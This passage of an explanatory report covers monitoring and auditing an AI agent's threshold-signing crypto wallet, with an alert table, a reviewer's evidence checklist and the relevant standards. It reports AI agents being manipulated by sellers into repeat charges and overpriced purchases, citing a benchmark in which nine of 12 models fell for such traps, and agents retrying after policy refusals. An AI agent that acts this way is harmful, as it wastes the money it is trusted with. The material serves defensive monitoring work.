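The CryptoCurrency Certification Consortium's *CCSS Details v9.0* sets out a three-level audit standard for systems that hold cryptocurrency. Level II requires continuous monitoring of logs with real-time alerts, and the company must keep the logs for at least a year. Only Level III requires monitoring of the blockchain. An agent wallet should have blockchain monitoring from the first day, because a thief who has rebuilt the key can sign without leaving any record in the signers' logs.

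| What to watch for | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A payment on the ledger that fewer than two signers logged | Stolen key shares | Move the remaining money to a new key |
| A sudden rise in refusals | A misled agent or a mistake in the policy | Suspend the agent's credential |
| Repeated signing failures involving one signer | An attack on the key shares, as at THORChain | Stop signing with that machine |
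| Signers with different policy versions | A missed update | Pause the outdated signer |
| Repeat purchases or prices above the seller's list | A dishonest seller or a confused agent | Remove the seller from the allowlist |
| Any request to loosen the policy, export the key or restore a share | A compromised administrator | Call all three administrators |

The company should create the new key, and test a way to move the money to it, before anything goes wrong.

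Alerts about refusals should count sessions as well as refused calls, because one agent that keeps retrying could otherwise look like a widespread attack. In the part of Uchibeke's test where the policy allowed no payments, agents often retried after a refusal, and 4,960 runs produced 9,385 refused calls.

The signers usually approve repeat purchases and inflated prices. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Nine models fell for a seller's trap at least once, and repeat charges and quotes above the list price made up 79% of these cases. The company can catch many of them by comparing payments with its record of delivered files and the sellers' published prices.

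### What an outside reviewer should ask to see

Zealynx, a company that audits blockchain software, suggests asking exactly which transactions the agent can compose, under what policy and review, and to which destinations. The company should be able to answer with documents and records:

- The current loss table, with the wallet's balance and a list of everyone who can change the policy or reach a key share.
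- The assumptions behind the design. *evaluating mpc*, a reviewer's checklist, begins with whether the designers have written these down, since an assumption may not hold in a particular deployment.
- The results of the acceptance tests, with dates and software versions.
- Each signer's log entries for payments and refusals that the reviewer selects. The reviewer should apply the recorded policy version to each request and get the same decision.
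- An inventory of keys, key shares and backups, and the record of the last rehearsal for a stolen key. CCSS requires the inventory at Level I and a yearly rehearsal at Level III.
- Reports from independent security tests, covering the software now in use. CCSS warns that companies sometimes publish an audit of a smart contract and then deploy a newer version that nobody has audited.

The reviewer can search for the signing library in the collection of real bugs announced in zkSecurity's *New on mpcsec.org* (2026). The same project provides an instruction file for reviewing code with AI models.

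Formal standards cover parts of this work. VARA, Dubai's virtual assets regulator, expects more than half of a wallet's signers to approve high-value operations, which a 2-of-3 wallet satisfies, and expects the signers to be in different places. The Blockchain Security Standards Council's key management standard has a section on threshold signing, according to Open Security Architecture's *Blockchain Security Standards Council (BSSC) Standards*. Turnkey, whose employee edited the standard, says it covers keys from generation to retirement.

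CCSS certification is useful evidence that a company looks after its keys, but the standard contains little about automatic spending limits. At Level II, it requires the company to verify the destination and amount through an approved channel before using a key. A wallet could meet the standard's requirements for keys and still let ten simultaneous payments exceed its daily limit, so the reviewer should repeat at least the simultaneous-payment test in person.
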